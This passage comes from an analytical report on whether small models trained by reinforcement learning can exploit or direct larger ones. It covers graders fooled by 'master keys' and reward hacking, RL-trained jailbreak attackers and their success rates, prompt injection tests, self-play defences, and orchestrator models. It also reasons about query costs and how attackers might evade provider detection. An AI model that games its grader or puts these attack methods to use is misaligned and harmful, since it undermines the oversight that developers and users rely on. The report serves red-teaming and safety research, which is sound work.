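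The published Go tests all used older networks. KataGo released its first version with support for transformers in July 2026 and planned to use them in its main training run. In August, the Chinese champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that deliberately foolish play can still beat the best Go programs, even with a nine-stone handicap, according to 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark was about the method in general and was not a test of the new networks.

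### When the stronger model is the grader

The rules of Go determine who wins, but when developers train a language model, they often use another model to score its answers. Like the Go adversary, the policy being trained faces a frozen model and earns a reward whenever that model makes a mistake in the policy's favour, even though nobody intended an attack.

*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that many graders accept answers with almost no content, such as the opening words of a solution with nothing after them. A policy can discover these answers, which the paper calls "master keys", by itself. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, describes a training run in which the policy collapsed into producing little except such openings because the grader kept rewarding them.

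The 2025 paper trained two graders, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, to resist master keys. Both remained accurate on ordinary answers. The smaller one judged 94.5% and 84.4% of answers correctly on two test sets, and the larger one 95.2% and 86.8%. But the test of their resistance used a known set of empty answers, much like the early tests of KataGo's repairs, so it does not show how well they would resist a policy trained to find new ones.

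In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a policy trained on school mathematics also learned to exploit its grader, this time by adding superfluous brackets and formatting tags. This raised its scores even though the grader, which had 1.5 billion parameters, could see the correct answer. The policy's scores rose sharply, while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell behind. Two methods that limit how training changes the policy prevented most of this, and one of them made a weak grader as useful as a stronger grader used without that method.

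*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, to grade medical answers against lists of criteria, with a panel of other graders as a reference. The policies were open models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. As training went on, the panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that GPT-4o-mini had newly credited, and this share grew at a similar rate for all three sizes. By the panel's standard, however, the policies ended training only 0.5–1.8% below their best point.

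OpenAI has not published GPT-4o-mini's size, so it is unknown whether the policies in this experiment were smaller than their grader. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reviews work that varied both sizes. In experiments with models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the grader's size mattered most, even when the grader was already far larger than the policy. An older study found that a policy with 6 billion parameters exploited its grader about as much as one with 1.2 billion. A small policy can therefore exploit its grader almost as well as a larger one can, though a larger grader gives some protection.

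### How often a policy must stumble on a weakness

A policy cannot learn to exploit a mistake it never triggers. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) tested this with a grader built to accept every answer that lacked the usual box around the final result. Each training run had 300 steps of 32 questions, with eight answers per question, for a total of 76,800 answers.

One policy began exploiting the flaw at step 150, after the grader had accepted about 300 such answers. Another, which had not been seeded with these answers, produced only five in its whole run and never learned to exploit the flaw. The grader rewarded every such answer, but the policy produced only about one in 15,000, too few to learn from. Wang and colleagues solved the same problem in Go with a curriculum that made early wins easier.

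### Which conditions hold for a commercial model

Exploitation was possible in these experiments because the victim stayed fixed and was easy to query, the reward was clear, and the learner could make very many attempts. A commercial language model only partly meets some of these conditions.

A model's weights usually stay the same between releases, but its provider can change the filters around it, switch to a different model or close an account at any time, and any of these can ruin an attack. The Go adversary that beat KataGo's newest network did poorly against a much older and weaker one, so its method was specific to certain versions. Tseng and colleagues propose defences that update while an attacker is still learning. *GPT-Red*, from 2026, trained attacking and defending language models together, so neither faced a fixed opponent.

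Attacks that need more queries are harder to carry out. Wang and colleagues' adversary played about a million training games. If it made 100 moves per game and used 600 search steps per move, it took about 60 billion steps, many of which used KataGo's network. This was feasible only because the researchers ran KataGo on their own computers. Sending 76,800 answers to a commercial grader is far easier, and would cost $768 at an assumed price of one cent each. Requests for marking also look harmless, so they would be much less conspicuous than tens of thousands of harmful requests.

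A grader's score serves as the reward, so the reward is always clear. When the aim is to get harmful help, a program can easily detect a refusal but often can't tell whether an answer is correct, except in tasks such as hacking.

Repeated attempts help only if some succeed. KataGo's attackers could start by training against weak early versions because the project had published them. Companies rarely release such versions of their closed models, so an attacker would have to practise on an older or open model and hope the method works on the target. In Go, the method transferred poorly when the attacking program applied it unchanged, but well when a person understood the idea and adapted it.

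Another difference is that the Go adversary benefits when KataGo plays badly and the policy benefits when its grader judges badly, while someone seeking uplift needs the strong model to answer well. Jailbreaking is the closest match to these experiments, because the attacker needs only one mistake, the failure to refuse, and can then use the model's full ability. A decomposition attack does not exploit a mistake by the strong model, so the weak model must learn to ask good questions, which the Go and grading experiments did not require.

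## Small language models trained to attack larger ones

Developers test their models by trying to make them misbehave, which is called red teaming. In automated red teaming, a language model acts as the attacker, and reinforcement learning can improve its attacks. The attacker writes an input, the target answers, and a judge (usually another model) scores how far the answer achieves the attack's goal. Training uses this score as the reward to update the attacker. The target's weights normally stay fixed, as KataGo's did in the Go experiments.

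Most researchers in this field want to find weaknesses so that developers can fix them. Their experiments also partly test the prediction that a weak model could learn to exploit a strong one, though the attackers learn to jailbreak the target rather than to split a task into harmless questions.

### Early attackers and the loss of variety

The method goes back to *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which used a language model to try to make a chatbot produce offensive replies. The attacker and the chatbot both ran on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, so this did not yet test a weak model against a strong one. A classifier with 1.4 billion parameters judged the replies.

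Before any training, the attacker asked half a million questions, and 3.7% of them, more than 18,000, drew an offensive reply. Perez and colleagues trained the attacker to imitate the successful questions before starting reinforcement learning, so it had successes to learn from at the start. The most effective attacker succeeded more than 40% of the time, but 78% of its questions contained the same word.

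An attacker gets the same reward for repeating a trick as for finding a new one, so it has no incentive to look further. Perez and colleagues added a penalty for drifting from the starting model. A stronger penalty kept the questions more varied but made them less effective. *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this penalty keeps the attacker close to a model that may be bad at attacking, and adds a reward for novelty instead. *DiveR-CT* (2024) does not maximize the harm score, which leaves the attacker freer to pursue novelty. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming*, start from a varied set of goals, each with its own scoring criteria.

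### Attackers of 7 to 14 billion parameters against GPT-4.1

In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train three open Qwen models, with 7, 9 and 14 billion parameters, to jailbreak OpenAI's much more capable GPT-4.1. GPT-4.1 also served as the judge during training. In the final tests, they used a separate classifier to determine whether GPT-4.1's answers were harmful.

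The table gives the percentage of harmful requests on which each attacker succeeded. These requests are from HarmBench, a standard collection, and the training requests came from a different one.

| Attacker | Messages allowed | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | One | 29.0 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Up to five | 37.0 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | One | 0.5 | 71.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | One | 33.0 | 79.5 |
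| Qwen2.5-14B | Up to five | 60.0 | 91.0 |

The 9-billion-parameter model reasons before it answers, and at first its reasoning nearly always led it to refuse the attacker's role. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave it extra rewards for its own reasoning and messages, so it could improve before its attacks worked. The refusals faded after about ten training steps.

Training seems to have done more than remove the attackers' reluctance, because models without refusals did worse than models trained to attack. One model without refusals, also with 14 billion parameters, succeeded on 55.0% of the requests in conversation, slightly less than the ordinary Qwen2.5-14B managed before training. A version of GPT-4o retrained to comply with harmful requests succeeded on 11.5%, or 35.5% when it followed a conversational attack method designed by people. SEMA, another group's trained attacker with only 3 billion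 parameters, reached 80.5%. Models seem to mostly lack the skill of attacking until someone trains them in it, and small models can learn it.

The trained attackers also worked on models they had not been trained against. When allowed several messages, the 14-billion-parameter attacker succeeded on 82–89% of the HarmBench requests against Phi-4-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. All three are smaller than the attacker and much less capable than GPT-4.1, so this is transfer from a strong target to weaker ones. Training an attacker on an open model and then using it against a stronger closed one would require transfer in the other direction.

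The attackers again settled on a narrow range of framings. Bullwinkel and colleagues tried two ways to make the attackers' wording less predictable. One had almost no effect. The other made the wording somewhat more varied but cut success from 83.9% to 73.4%, and the attacks still relied on the same basic idea. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new strategies rather than new words. Developers who want to find every weakness have good reason to do this, but a real attacker can keep using one trick until the provider blocks it.

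### Goals that were not in the training set

An attacker trained on one list of harmful requests may be of little use for anything else. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tested this in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026). They trained Qwen3-8B as the attacker, in separate runs against Gemma-3-12B, the larger Mixtral-8x22B and another copy of itself. A much bigger model wrote a scoring guide for each goal. The attacker's reward was 1 for a success, 0 for a failure and −0.2 for output that contained no usable attack.

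The best attacker's success rate was 85% on new requests for goals it had trained on, compared with 33.9% for the untrained model. On entirely new goals, training raised the rate only from 20.9% to 29.4%. Another attacker, trained against the copy of Qwen3-8B, reached 37.8% on the new goals, but Padmakumar and colleagues would not have picked it because they selected attackers by their performance on the goals used in training.

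The two tests also used different scoring methods. A language model with a scoring guide judged the familiar goals, much as in training, while fixed programs judged the new ones by checking the answer for particular features. For some new goals, both the trained and untrained models scored zero because the automatically written requests no longer matched what the program checked, so the scores may underestimate how much skill the attackers carried over. But success on some of the new goals peaked early in training, and Padmakumar and colleagues suspect that the attacker was overfitting to its training goals.

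Adding a reward for variety made some attackers both more varied and more successful on new goals, but other training runs with this reward collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Training the target at the same time

Researchers can also train the target. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained a single model as both attacker and defender. The attacker rewrote requests to get past the defender, which then answered them. Half of the 26,000 starting requests were harmless, and the defender lost points for refusing those, so it could not win by refusing everything.

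Liu and colleagues justify the method with a theorem. Let r(x, y) be the judge's score for answer y to prompt x, from −1 to 1, with negative scores for unsafe answers. The attacker A wants a low score and the defender D a high one:

min over A, max over D, of E[r(x, y)]

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. According to the theorem, the defender's answer to every possible prompt then scores at least zero. If the answer to one prompt scored below zero, the attacker could send that prompt every time, so the equilibrium score would also have to be negative. But under the proof's assumptions a plain refusal scores zero, so the defender could do better by refusing everything, and the two strategies would not be an equilibrium.

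Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training may never reach the outcome this guarantee describes. "Safe" means only that the judge gives a score of zero or more. Their actual rewards also include terms that the theorem leaves out. Even a perfect defender in this game would not stop a decomposition attack, in which each answer can be safe by the judge's standard.

Self-play made the models harder to attack but left large gaps. On a set of disguised harmful requests, the attack success rate fell from 67.5% to 21.4% against Llama-3.1-8B and from 74.2% to 37.2% against Qwen2.5-14B. Training the 14-billion-parameter model only on a fixed set of attacks left the rate at 50.5%. A more persistent attack, in which GPT-4o planned whole conversations, succeeded 66% of the time against the hardened 14-billion-parameter model, down from 76%. Several of these tests used different judges from the one in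 training, so the improvement was not just the result of overfitting to a single classifier.

Training against a defender that was also learning made the attacker's tactics more varied, too. Liu and colleagues sorted attacks into 35 tactics. An attacker trained against a fixed defender used a single tactic in 86.3% of its attacks. With self-play, no tactic made up more than 30% of attacks, presumably because a trick stops earning rewards once the defender learns to block it.

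Bullwinkel and colleagues also trained an attacker and a defender, but as two separate models. They report that the attacks still became narrow, even though the defender kept changing. Their hardened Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to 4.7% of HarmBench requests, down from 18.8%, but still failed on 24.0% of a collection of older jailbreaks, down from 39.3%. Bullwinkel and colleagues think the narrow attacks may explain this difference.

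They also found that the defender dominates if both models start untrained, because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones, so they trained the attacker first. The Go experiments similarly used far more computation to find attacks than to block them.

### New attackers against hardened models

Tests with old attacks made some of KataGo's repairs look better than they were. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) avoided this problem by training a new attacker against every defended model. Its defence pairs plain harmful requests with disguised versions of them, and trains the model until its internal activations just before it starts to respond are nearly the same for both. A model that refuses the plain request should then also refuse the disguised one.

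The attacker was Qwen2.5-7B, and the targets were five open reasoning models, including the larger GPT-OSS-20B. Each attacker practised on 15 harmful requests. It went through them three times, with eight parallel sessions of five tries per request, for a total of 1,800 answers from the target. The reward was the best score in a session. In the final test, an attacker had 40 tries at each request and needed only one success.

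| Target | No defence (% of requests) | Activation training (% of requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 100 | 14 |
| Qwen3-8B | 100 | 0 |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 97 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 88 | 33 |

An attacker that succeeds on only 5% of independent tries will break 87% of requests if it gets 40 tries at each (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). The middle column therefore measures how vulnerable the undefended models are to repeated attempts, not how much the attacker learned. The zeros in the last column are more informative, though they apply to an attacker that had only 1,800 answers to learn from. The defence also reduced the models' general ability somewhat. On a broad knowledge test, Qwen3-8B fell from 80.3% to 75.0% and GPT-OSS-20B from 83.1% to 75.2%.

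Shah and colleagues tested the same defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model processes. The injections had a harmless goal, which was to make the answer begin with a particular word. The attacker was a model with 1.5 billion parameters that received about 19,200 answers during training. With eight tries per example, it succeeded on 91–100% of the examples against undefended models and 37–96% against defended ones. Hand-written injections had already succeeded 82–88% of the time on these targets, so training a small model to write them may have added little.

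The attackers did not readily transfer to frontier models, according to Shah and colleagues, who give no figures for this.

### When every attempt fails

An attacker learns nothing from a target that always refuses, just as the weak model learns nothing when all eight of its attempts fail. Perez and colleagues avoided this by starting from known successes, and Bullwinkel and colleagues by scoring partial progress and the attacker's own text. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) mentions another remedy, which is to discard a group of attempts with identical rewards and draw a new one. This avoids useless updates, but it requires extra queries and doesn't help if the target never complies.

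A small test on newer models ran into this problem. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (Saban, 2026) tested prompt injection on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 as they carried out tasks in a web browser. An automatic search added random text to hand-written injections, with up to five tries for each of ten combinations of task and injection per model. All 100 tries failed, at a total cost of about $10.

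The search is related to reinforcement learning but simpler, and it did not train a model. Its reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure, and it stopped at the first success, so it never received a score that could guide its next try and was in effect guessing at random. Finding no successes in ten combinations per model would also be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 26% per combination. Saban says the result sets no limit on what trained attackers, or attackers with more queries, could achieve.

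Trained attackers have done well against older models. RL-Hammer, which Saban cites, succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o and 26% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The newer models' resistance depended on the setting. In a separate test with coding agents, hand-written injections succeeded up to 100% of the time against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 79% against GPT-5.4.

### Errors by the judge

An attacker learns whatever the judge rewards, which may not be what its trainer wanted. Under Bullwinkel and colleagues' scoring rule, a completely harmless answer still earns half the maximum reward if it is on topic and highly detailed. They measured their final results with a different classifier, so it is less likely that the attackers had only learned to elicit such answers.

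Liu and colleagues saw a related problem when they trained an attacker against a fixed defender. The attacker was supposed to preserve the intent of each request, harmful or harmless, but by the end of training it did so only about 60% of the time, even though its success rate stayed high. Padmakumar and colleagues found that when they trained an attacker on a single goal and used one of their fixed programs as the reward, its attacks became simpler and it did more reward hacking, meaning it produced outputs that satisfied the program without achieving the goal. Using many goals, each with its own scoring guide, largely prevented this.

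Nearly all of these results have a more basic limitation, which is that the judges look for answers that appear harmful and on topic, and nobody checks whether the instructions would work. The success rates therefore do not measure uplift. A small model may already be able to produce much of what GPT-4.1 outputs in response to a simple harmful request.

### Queries and exposure to the provider

Training an attacker takes thousands of queries, but the cost is modest. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained each attacker for 200 steps. If each step used four requests with eight attempts each, the single-message attacker received 6,400 answers from GPT-4.1. The conversational attacker, which started from the trained single-message attacker, made four attempts per request with three messages each, so it received at most 9,600 more. If each answer cost one cent, all 16,000 would cost $160, plus the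 cost of judging them.

Other designs need far more answers from the target. Padmakumar and colleagues had 36,220 training prompts and got the best results on familiar goals after three passes through them. That takes more than 108,000 answers even with one attempt per prompt, and GRPO needs several. They could collect this many because they ran the targets themselves.

Detection is probably a greater obstacle to the attacker than price. An attacker who trains directly on a closed model sends its provider thousands of undisguised or badly disguised harmful requests, and the early ones mostly fail. The provider's filters are most likely to detect requests like these, and if the provider closes the account, the training ends. The red-teaming papers measure whether the target model complies, but they generally do not address whether the attacker would have been stopped partway through training.

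Training on an open model would avoid this exposure, but the attacks would then have to work on a stronger and better defended target, and these papers offer little evidence that they would.

### Success and the capability gap

Untrained attackers do worse as their targets become more capable. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured this on more than 600 pairs of attacker and target. They removed the refusals from 22 open models and had them use four existing jailbreak methods, with up to 25 tries per request. No attacker carried over what it learned from one conversation to the next.

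Panfilov and colleagues measured capability with MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. To compare scores, they used the logit, logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)), which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. The capability gap is

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and a straight line relates it to the success rate S. For the typical target, the line is

logit(S) = 1.73δ − 0.79

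If attacker and target have equal scores, δ is 0 and S is about 31%. If the attacker scores 50% and the target 73%, δ is about −1 and S falls to 7%. However, four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores would predict, which Panfilov and colleagues attribute to heavy safety training.

This relation is encouraging for providers because it suggests that a weak attacker should become less dangerous as the strong models improve. But it describes attackers that were not trained to attack. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge that such training might produce a jump in attacking skill that their framework would miss, since it uses MMLU-Pro as a proxy for that skill. They also found that better attack methods shift the whole curve, so an attacker can succeed across a wider capability gap.

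Training could raise an attacker's success by making it more capable in general, which would narrow the capability gap between attacker and target and move the pair along the same curve relating that gap to success. Or it could raise success without changing the gap, which would shift the curve.

The results from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that training shifts the curve relating attack success to general capability. In conversation, training raised the 7-billion-parameter attacker's success rate against GPT-4.1 from 37.0% to 84.5%. On the curve for the typical target, an untrained attacker would need to improve from 50% to about 78% on MMLU-Pro for an equal gain in logits. They do not report the attackers' general scores after training, but 400 steps of jailbreak training are very unlikely to have added that much general knowledge. The trained 7-billion-parameter model also did much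 better than the untrained 14-billion-parameter one (60.0%) and the version of GPT-4o without refusals, reversing the order that capability alone would predict.

Capability still matters among trained attackers. On HarmBench, the 14-billion-parameter model stayed ahead of the 7-billion-parameter model by 10 points with one message and by 6.5 points in a conversation.

It is unknown how far the curve shifts for stronger targets, because none of these studies trained attackers against increasingly capable targets and then fitted the curve again. GPT-4.1, released in 2025, is well behind the current frontier, and the untrained Qwen2.5 attackers beat it often enough to give training some successes to reinforce. The 9-billion-parameter model almost never did at first, but mainly because it refused the attacker's role. If the capability gap were wider, even a willing attacker might almost never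 succeed before training, and the reward would then carry little information. Practising first on weaker targets might help, as it did in Go, but only if what the attacker learned still worked on the stronger ones.

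## Small models trained to direct larger ones

A weak model can carry out a decomposition attack without jailbreaking the strong one, but it has to send useful queries and make good use of the replies. Researchers have trained small models to do this on harmless tasks such as mathematics, programming and trivia. They usually want to improve a commercial model whose weights they can't change, or to get equally good results for less money.

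The training follows much the same pattern each time. A small model π reads a task x and writes some text z, such as a hint or a list of sub-questions. A large model p reads z and produces an output y, and a reward R scores that output. Li, Peng and colleagues (2023), in *Guiding Large Language Models via Directional Stimulus Prompting*, write the goal as maximizing

J(θ) = E[R(x, y)], with z drawn from π(z | x) and y from p(y | x, z)

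where θ stands for the small model's parameters. Training changes only these parameters. The large model is a fixed part of the surroundings, as KataGo was for the Go adversary, except that the small model now earns more when the large one does well.

### Sub-questions for a larger solver

Juneja, Dutta and colleagues (2023), in *Small Language Models Fine-tuned to Coordinate Larger Language Models Improve Complex Reasoning*, trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model to split problems for OpenAI's text-davinci-003, which has 175 billion parameters. The system handles each problem in four steps:

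1. The solver attempts the problem.
2. The small model reads the problem and the attempt, and writes sub-questions.
3. The solver answers the sub-questions in order, with its earlier answers in view.
4. The solver attempts the original problem again, with all of this in its prompt.

A problem with n sub-questions takes n + 2 calls to the solver.

The small model first learned to imitate 7,000 sets of sub-questions that text-davinci-003 had written from worked solutions. It was then trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward that summed five terms. One term measured whether the final answer was right. The other four measured whether the sub-questions covered the names and numbers in the problem, whether each answer fitted its sub-question, and (in two terms) how closely the solver's reasoning followed a worked solution. These four terms let the small model learn even when the final answer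 is wrong, but the last two require a worked solution to the problem.

On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, the solver scored 41.6% alone and 54.5% with the trained model's sub-questions. When text-davinci-003 wrote the sub-questions itself, without special training, the score was 45.4%, so splitting the problem and making extra calls explain only a small part of the gain. The trained model also raised the solver's scores by 4 to 12 percentage points in all seven areas of competition mathematics that Juneja and colleagues tested, although text-davinci-003's own sub-questions worked slightly better in geometry. The main comparisons omit the 13-billion-parameter model before training and after imitation alone, so they don't show how much the reinforcement learning contributed.

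The skill carried over to harder problems. On questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam, the solver's physics and mathematics scores rose from around 10%, which is close to guessing, to about 22%. The skill also carried over to two other solvers, with 13 and 33 billion parameters, but both were much weaker than the one used in training. An attacker would more likely need the reverse, a model that is trained with a cheap solver and then directs a stronger one.

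### Hints and advice

A small model can also help a larger one without splitting up the task. Li and colleagues used models with 220 million and 750 million parameters to write short hints for ChatGPT and two other OpenAI models. For news summaries, the hint was a list of keywords, and the reward measured how much ChatGPT's summary overlapped with a reference summary, with a bonus for each keyword that appeared in the reference. During training, ChatGPT wrote four summaries per hint, and the reward used their average score.

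The hints raised ChatGPT's scores by one or two points over ordinary prompting, and reinforcement learning did better than imitation alone. ChatGPT could already summarize an article, so the small model mostly learned what the reference summaries tended to emphasize.

Asawa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How to Train Your Advisor*, trained small open models, such as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, to write free-form advice for a large model on each task. In the simplest version, the large model reads the task and the advice and answers once. For tax returns, the large model makes an attempt, the adviser comments on it, and the large model revises, which takes two calls. For software repairs, the adviser gives advice after every five actions, up to a limit of 40 actions. They trained the adviser with GRPO, using a reward that depends only on the large model's final result. In the software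 task, the reward was 0 for a failed repair and between 0.5 and 1 for a successful one, with more for fewer steps.

| Task and measure | Large model in training | Alone | Untrained adviser | Trained adviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % correct | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 52.0 | 76.8 |
| Translation from Kalamang, score out of 100 | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 33.2 | 45.8 |
| Software repairs, average steps | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 13.7 | 14.4 |

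The untrained adviser made the tax results worse. It saved steps on the software repairs, but the share of successful repairs fell from 61.2% to 52.6%. After training, the adviser saved nearly as many steps without lowering that share.

These experiments give the best evidence that an adviser trained with a cheap model can help a stronger one it was not trained with. Without further training, the tax adviser raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 67.2% to 85.6%. The software adviser cut Gemini 3 Pro's average from 31.7 steps to 26.3 without reducing its success rate. The translation adviser raised GPT-5's score only from 46.2 to 47.8, probably because GPT-5 already had most of the knowledge the adviser could supply. The tax test had just 25 returns, so the 18-point gain amounts to four or five more correct returns, but every transfer improved the result. Some transfers also worked across companies.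 The translation adviser, trained with an OpenAI model, raised the score of Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 from 40.2 to 45.1.

Advisers can also discover information they are not given. In one task, each of five users preferred reviews of a particular length, but the prompts did not include these preferences. The adviser learned them almost perfectly from the rewards alone, and the system scored 0.94 out of 1.

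Training a 7-billion-parameter model to advise GPT-4o mini did not significantly improve the larger model's results on a standard set of mathematics problems. Asawa and colleagues explain that GPT-4o mini was already better at the subject than the adviser could become through training.

### Choosing among several models

More recent systems let the small model choose among larger ones. The small model's role is then closer to that of the orchestrator in a decomposition attack, since it decides which model to query, what to ask and when to stop.

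In *Router-R1*, Zhang, Feng and You (2025) trained models with 3 billion parameters to answer factual questions with help from six larger open models. The small model reasons, sends a query to a model of its choice, reads the reply, and then either answers or asks again, up to a limit of four calls. Badly formatted output received a reward of −1. Otherwise, the reward was 1 if the answer exactly matched the reference and 0 if it did not. An optional term penalized expensive calls, but the main results did not use it.

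*ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao et al., 2025) trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, to use web search, a code interpreter and other language models, including GPT-5, over up to 50 turns. GPT-5 also judged whether answers were correct. Failed attempts received no reward, while the reward for successful ones also depended on their cost, their speed and the user's preferences among tools.

The Japanese company Sakana AI built a third system, the Conductor, which Nielsen, Cetin and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning to Orchestrate Agents in Natural Language with the Conductor*. Its 7-billion-parameter model writes a whole plan at the start, with up to five steps and an average of three. For each step, it chooses a model, writes an instruction and specifies whether the chosen model receives the earlier answers. The reward is 0 for a plan that a program cannot read, 0.5 for a readable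 plan that produces a wrong answer, and 1 for a right answer.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each of the three systems solved. Humanity's Last Exam contains very hard academic questions, FRAMES requires combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, and τ²-Bench simulates customer service.

| System and test | Large model without a director | Untrained small director | Trained small director |
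|---|---|---|---|
| *Router-R1*, seven question sets | 33.8 | 32.9 | 41.6 |
| *ToolOrchestra*, Humanity's Last Exam | 35.1 | 30.6 | 37.1 |
| *ToolOrchestra*, FRAMES | 74.0 | 68.9 | 76.3 |
| *ToolOrchestra*, τ²-Bench | 77.7 | 72.3 | 80.2 |
| Conductor, seven mixed tests | 74.8 | not reported | 77.3 |

The large model is GPT-5 in the last four rows, with search and code tools in the three *ToolOrchestra* rows. In the *Router-R1* row, a fixed rule always consulted the largest model, but the small model still wrote the final answer, so 33.8% is not really the large model's own score. Exact matching also exaggerates the benefit of training in that row, since a model can score higher by learning how the reference answers are worded. On a measure that credits partial matches, the trained model's lead over the fixed rule falls from 7.8 points to 4.5.

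Training also reduced the *ToolOrchestra* model's calls to GPT-5 from an average of six per task to 1.6, partly because the model made more use of cheaper models. The average cost on the first two tests fell from 27.6 to 9.2 cents.

Nielsen and colleagues also compared the Conductor with directors much stronger than the untrained 7-billion-parameter model, though these had not been trained for the role either. The Conductor averaged 75.6% on four tests, compared with 71.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.0% for GPT-5. The large models tended to rely on fixed assumptions about other models' strengths, and had no feedback to correct those assumptions.

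The evidence is mixed on whether trained directors work well with unfamiliar models. The Conductor was tested with different sets of models, but these were all subsets of the ones it had trained with. Zhang and colleagues added two new models to the original six, and the average score on four question sets rose only from 45.8% to 46.3%. Su and colleagues ran a harder test, replacing the language models with ones not used in training, including Claude Opus 4.1. The trained director scored 22.0% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 12.6% for the untrained one and 19.8% for Opus with only search and code tools. It also came first on the other two tests. However, the new models were not stronger than those used in training, since GPT-5 had done better than Opus on all three tests.

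*E³-Orch* (2026) keeps the same division of labour and trains only the orchestrator, which sets milestones, assigns the work and replans when results come back. The reward combines performance, cost and whether the plans are complete enough to carry out. During training, the system tries alternatives at the orchestrator's decision points and compares the outcomes.

### What training adds to access

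Researchers studying harmless tasks usually test whether a directed system beats the best large model. Uplift, however, is the improvement over the weak model alone, so a system that falls short of GPT-5 could still help an attacker a great deal.

The *ToolOrchestra* results roughly separate the benefit of access to other models from the benefit of training. On Humanity's Last Exam, Qwen3-8B scored 4.7% with search and code tools. Access to GPT-5 and the other language models raised this to 30.6% without training, and training raised it to 37.1%. Training therefore accounts for 6.5 of the 32.4 points gained, or about 20%. The shares on FRAMES and τ²-Bench are 15% and 20%. If misuse worked the same way, an untrained agent loop would provide most of the uplift, and the second of the 2024 predictions would matter less than the first.

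That comparison may understate how much training could help an attacker. The untrained Qwen3-8B could pass difficult questions to GPT-5 nearly unchanged, which takes little skill. An orchestrator that has to hide its purpose cannot do this, and the weaker orchestrators that Russinovich and colleagues tested often failed to make good use of a consultant, which leaves more room for training to help.

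Two of the Conductor's results, however, suggest that better questions contribute less than the headline scores imply. When every step of its plans went to GPT-5, the average on three tests was only 1.2 points higher than GPT-5's own. Most of this came from a 30-problem mathematics contest, where the gain was less than one problem. Nielsen and colleagues also trained a version that could choose models but not write instructions, so every model received the same request to solve the question. It scored 5.7 points lower on programming but less than a point lower on the other three tests. Much of the Conductor's advantage therefore came from picking and combining models with different strengths, which an attacker with only one strong model could not do.

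### From harmless tasks to refused ones

The main reason to take the prediction seriously is that these skills transfer. Models of 3 to 13 billion parameters learned to direct larger ones, and what they learned worked on new problems and, in some cases, with stronger models. The decomposer that Brown and colleagues trained on harmless questions with supervised learning also worked on questions that models refuse to answer.

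If practice on harmless tasks is enough, an attacker would also avoid the risk of detection that comes with training a jailbreaker, because questions about mathematics or trivia would not make a provider suspicious. The number of calls is not a serious barrier either. Training the Conductor took two data-centre GPUs and produced 51,200 plans, or roughly 150,000 calls at three per plan. Asawa and colleagues estimate that 32,000 calls to a frontier model would cost thousands of dollars, so they trained with cheaper models.

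But none of the harmless tasks required the small model to hide anything. Juneja and colleagues' solver receives the full problem at the beginning and end. Asawa and colleagues' large model sees the task alongside the advice, and the Conductor passes the user's question to the first model in its plan. *Router-R1* could have asked narrower questions, but in Zhang and colleagues' printed examples, its first query usually repeats the whole question. Repeating the question makes sense when the larger model will answer it. On a harmful task, it would reveal the purpose immediately, so some of what the small model learned would hinder an attacker.

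The division of labour also differs. When the small model gives hints or advice, the large model writes the final product. In a decomposition attack, the large model can't write the final product without seeing the harmful goal, so the weak model has to assemble it. *Router-R1* comes closest in this respect, but its final products are short factual answers, which are much easier to assemble than a working attack on a computer network.

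### Rewards, credit and refusals

An attacker might instead train the small model directly on harmful tasks. Outside hacking, though, many of these tasks lack a test as clear as the reference answers, worked solutions and software tests that the systems above learned from. In biology, for example, checking whether instructions work would take laboratory experiments, which nobody can run tens of thousands of times. If a language model graded the answers instead, the small model might learn to write text that only looks dangerous.

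Even with a reliable test, it is hard to tell which questions helped. A task might involve 20 questions and produce one reward at the end, which GRPO applies equally to all of them. The large model's answers also vary from one run to the next. Suppose a good question leads to success 60% of the time and a poor one 40% of the time. If the trainer tries each once, the poor question does better 16% of the time (0.4 × 0.4), and the two tie 48% of the time. Asawa and colleagues note that averaging several of the large model's answers to the same advice would reduce this noise, but they found the extra calls too expensive. Branching, as in *E³-Orch*, addresses the problem more directly by comparing different decisions made at the same point, though it also needs more calls.

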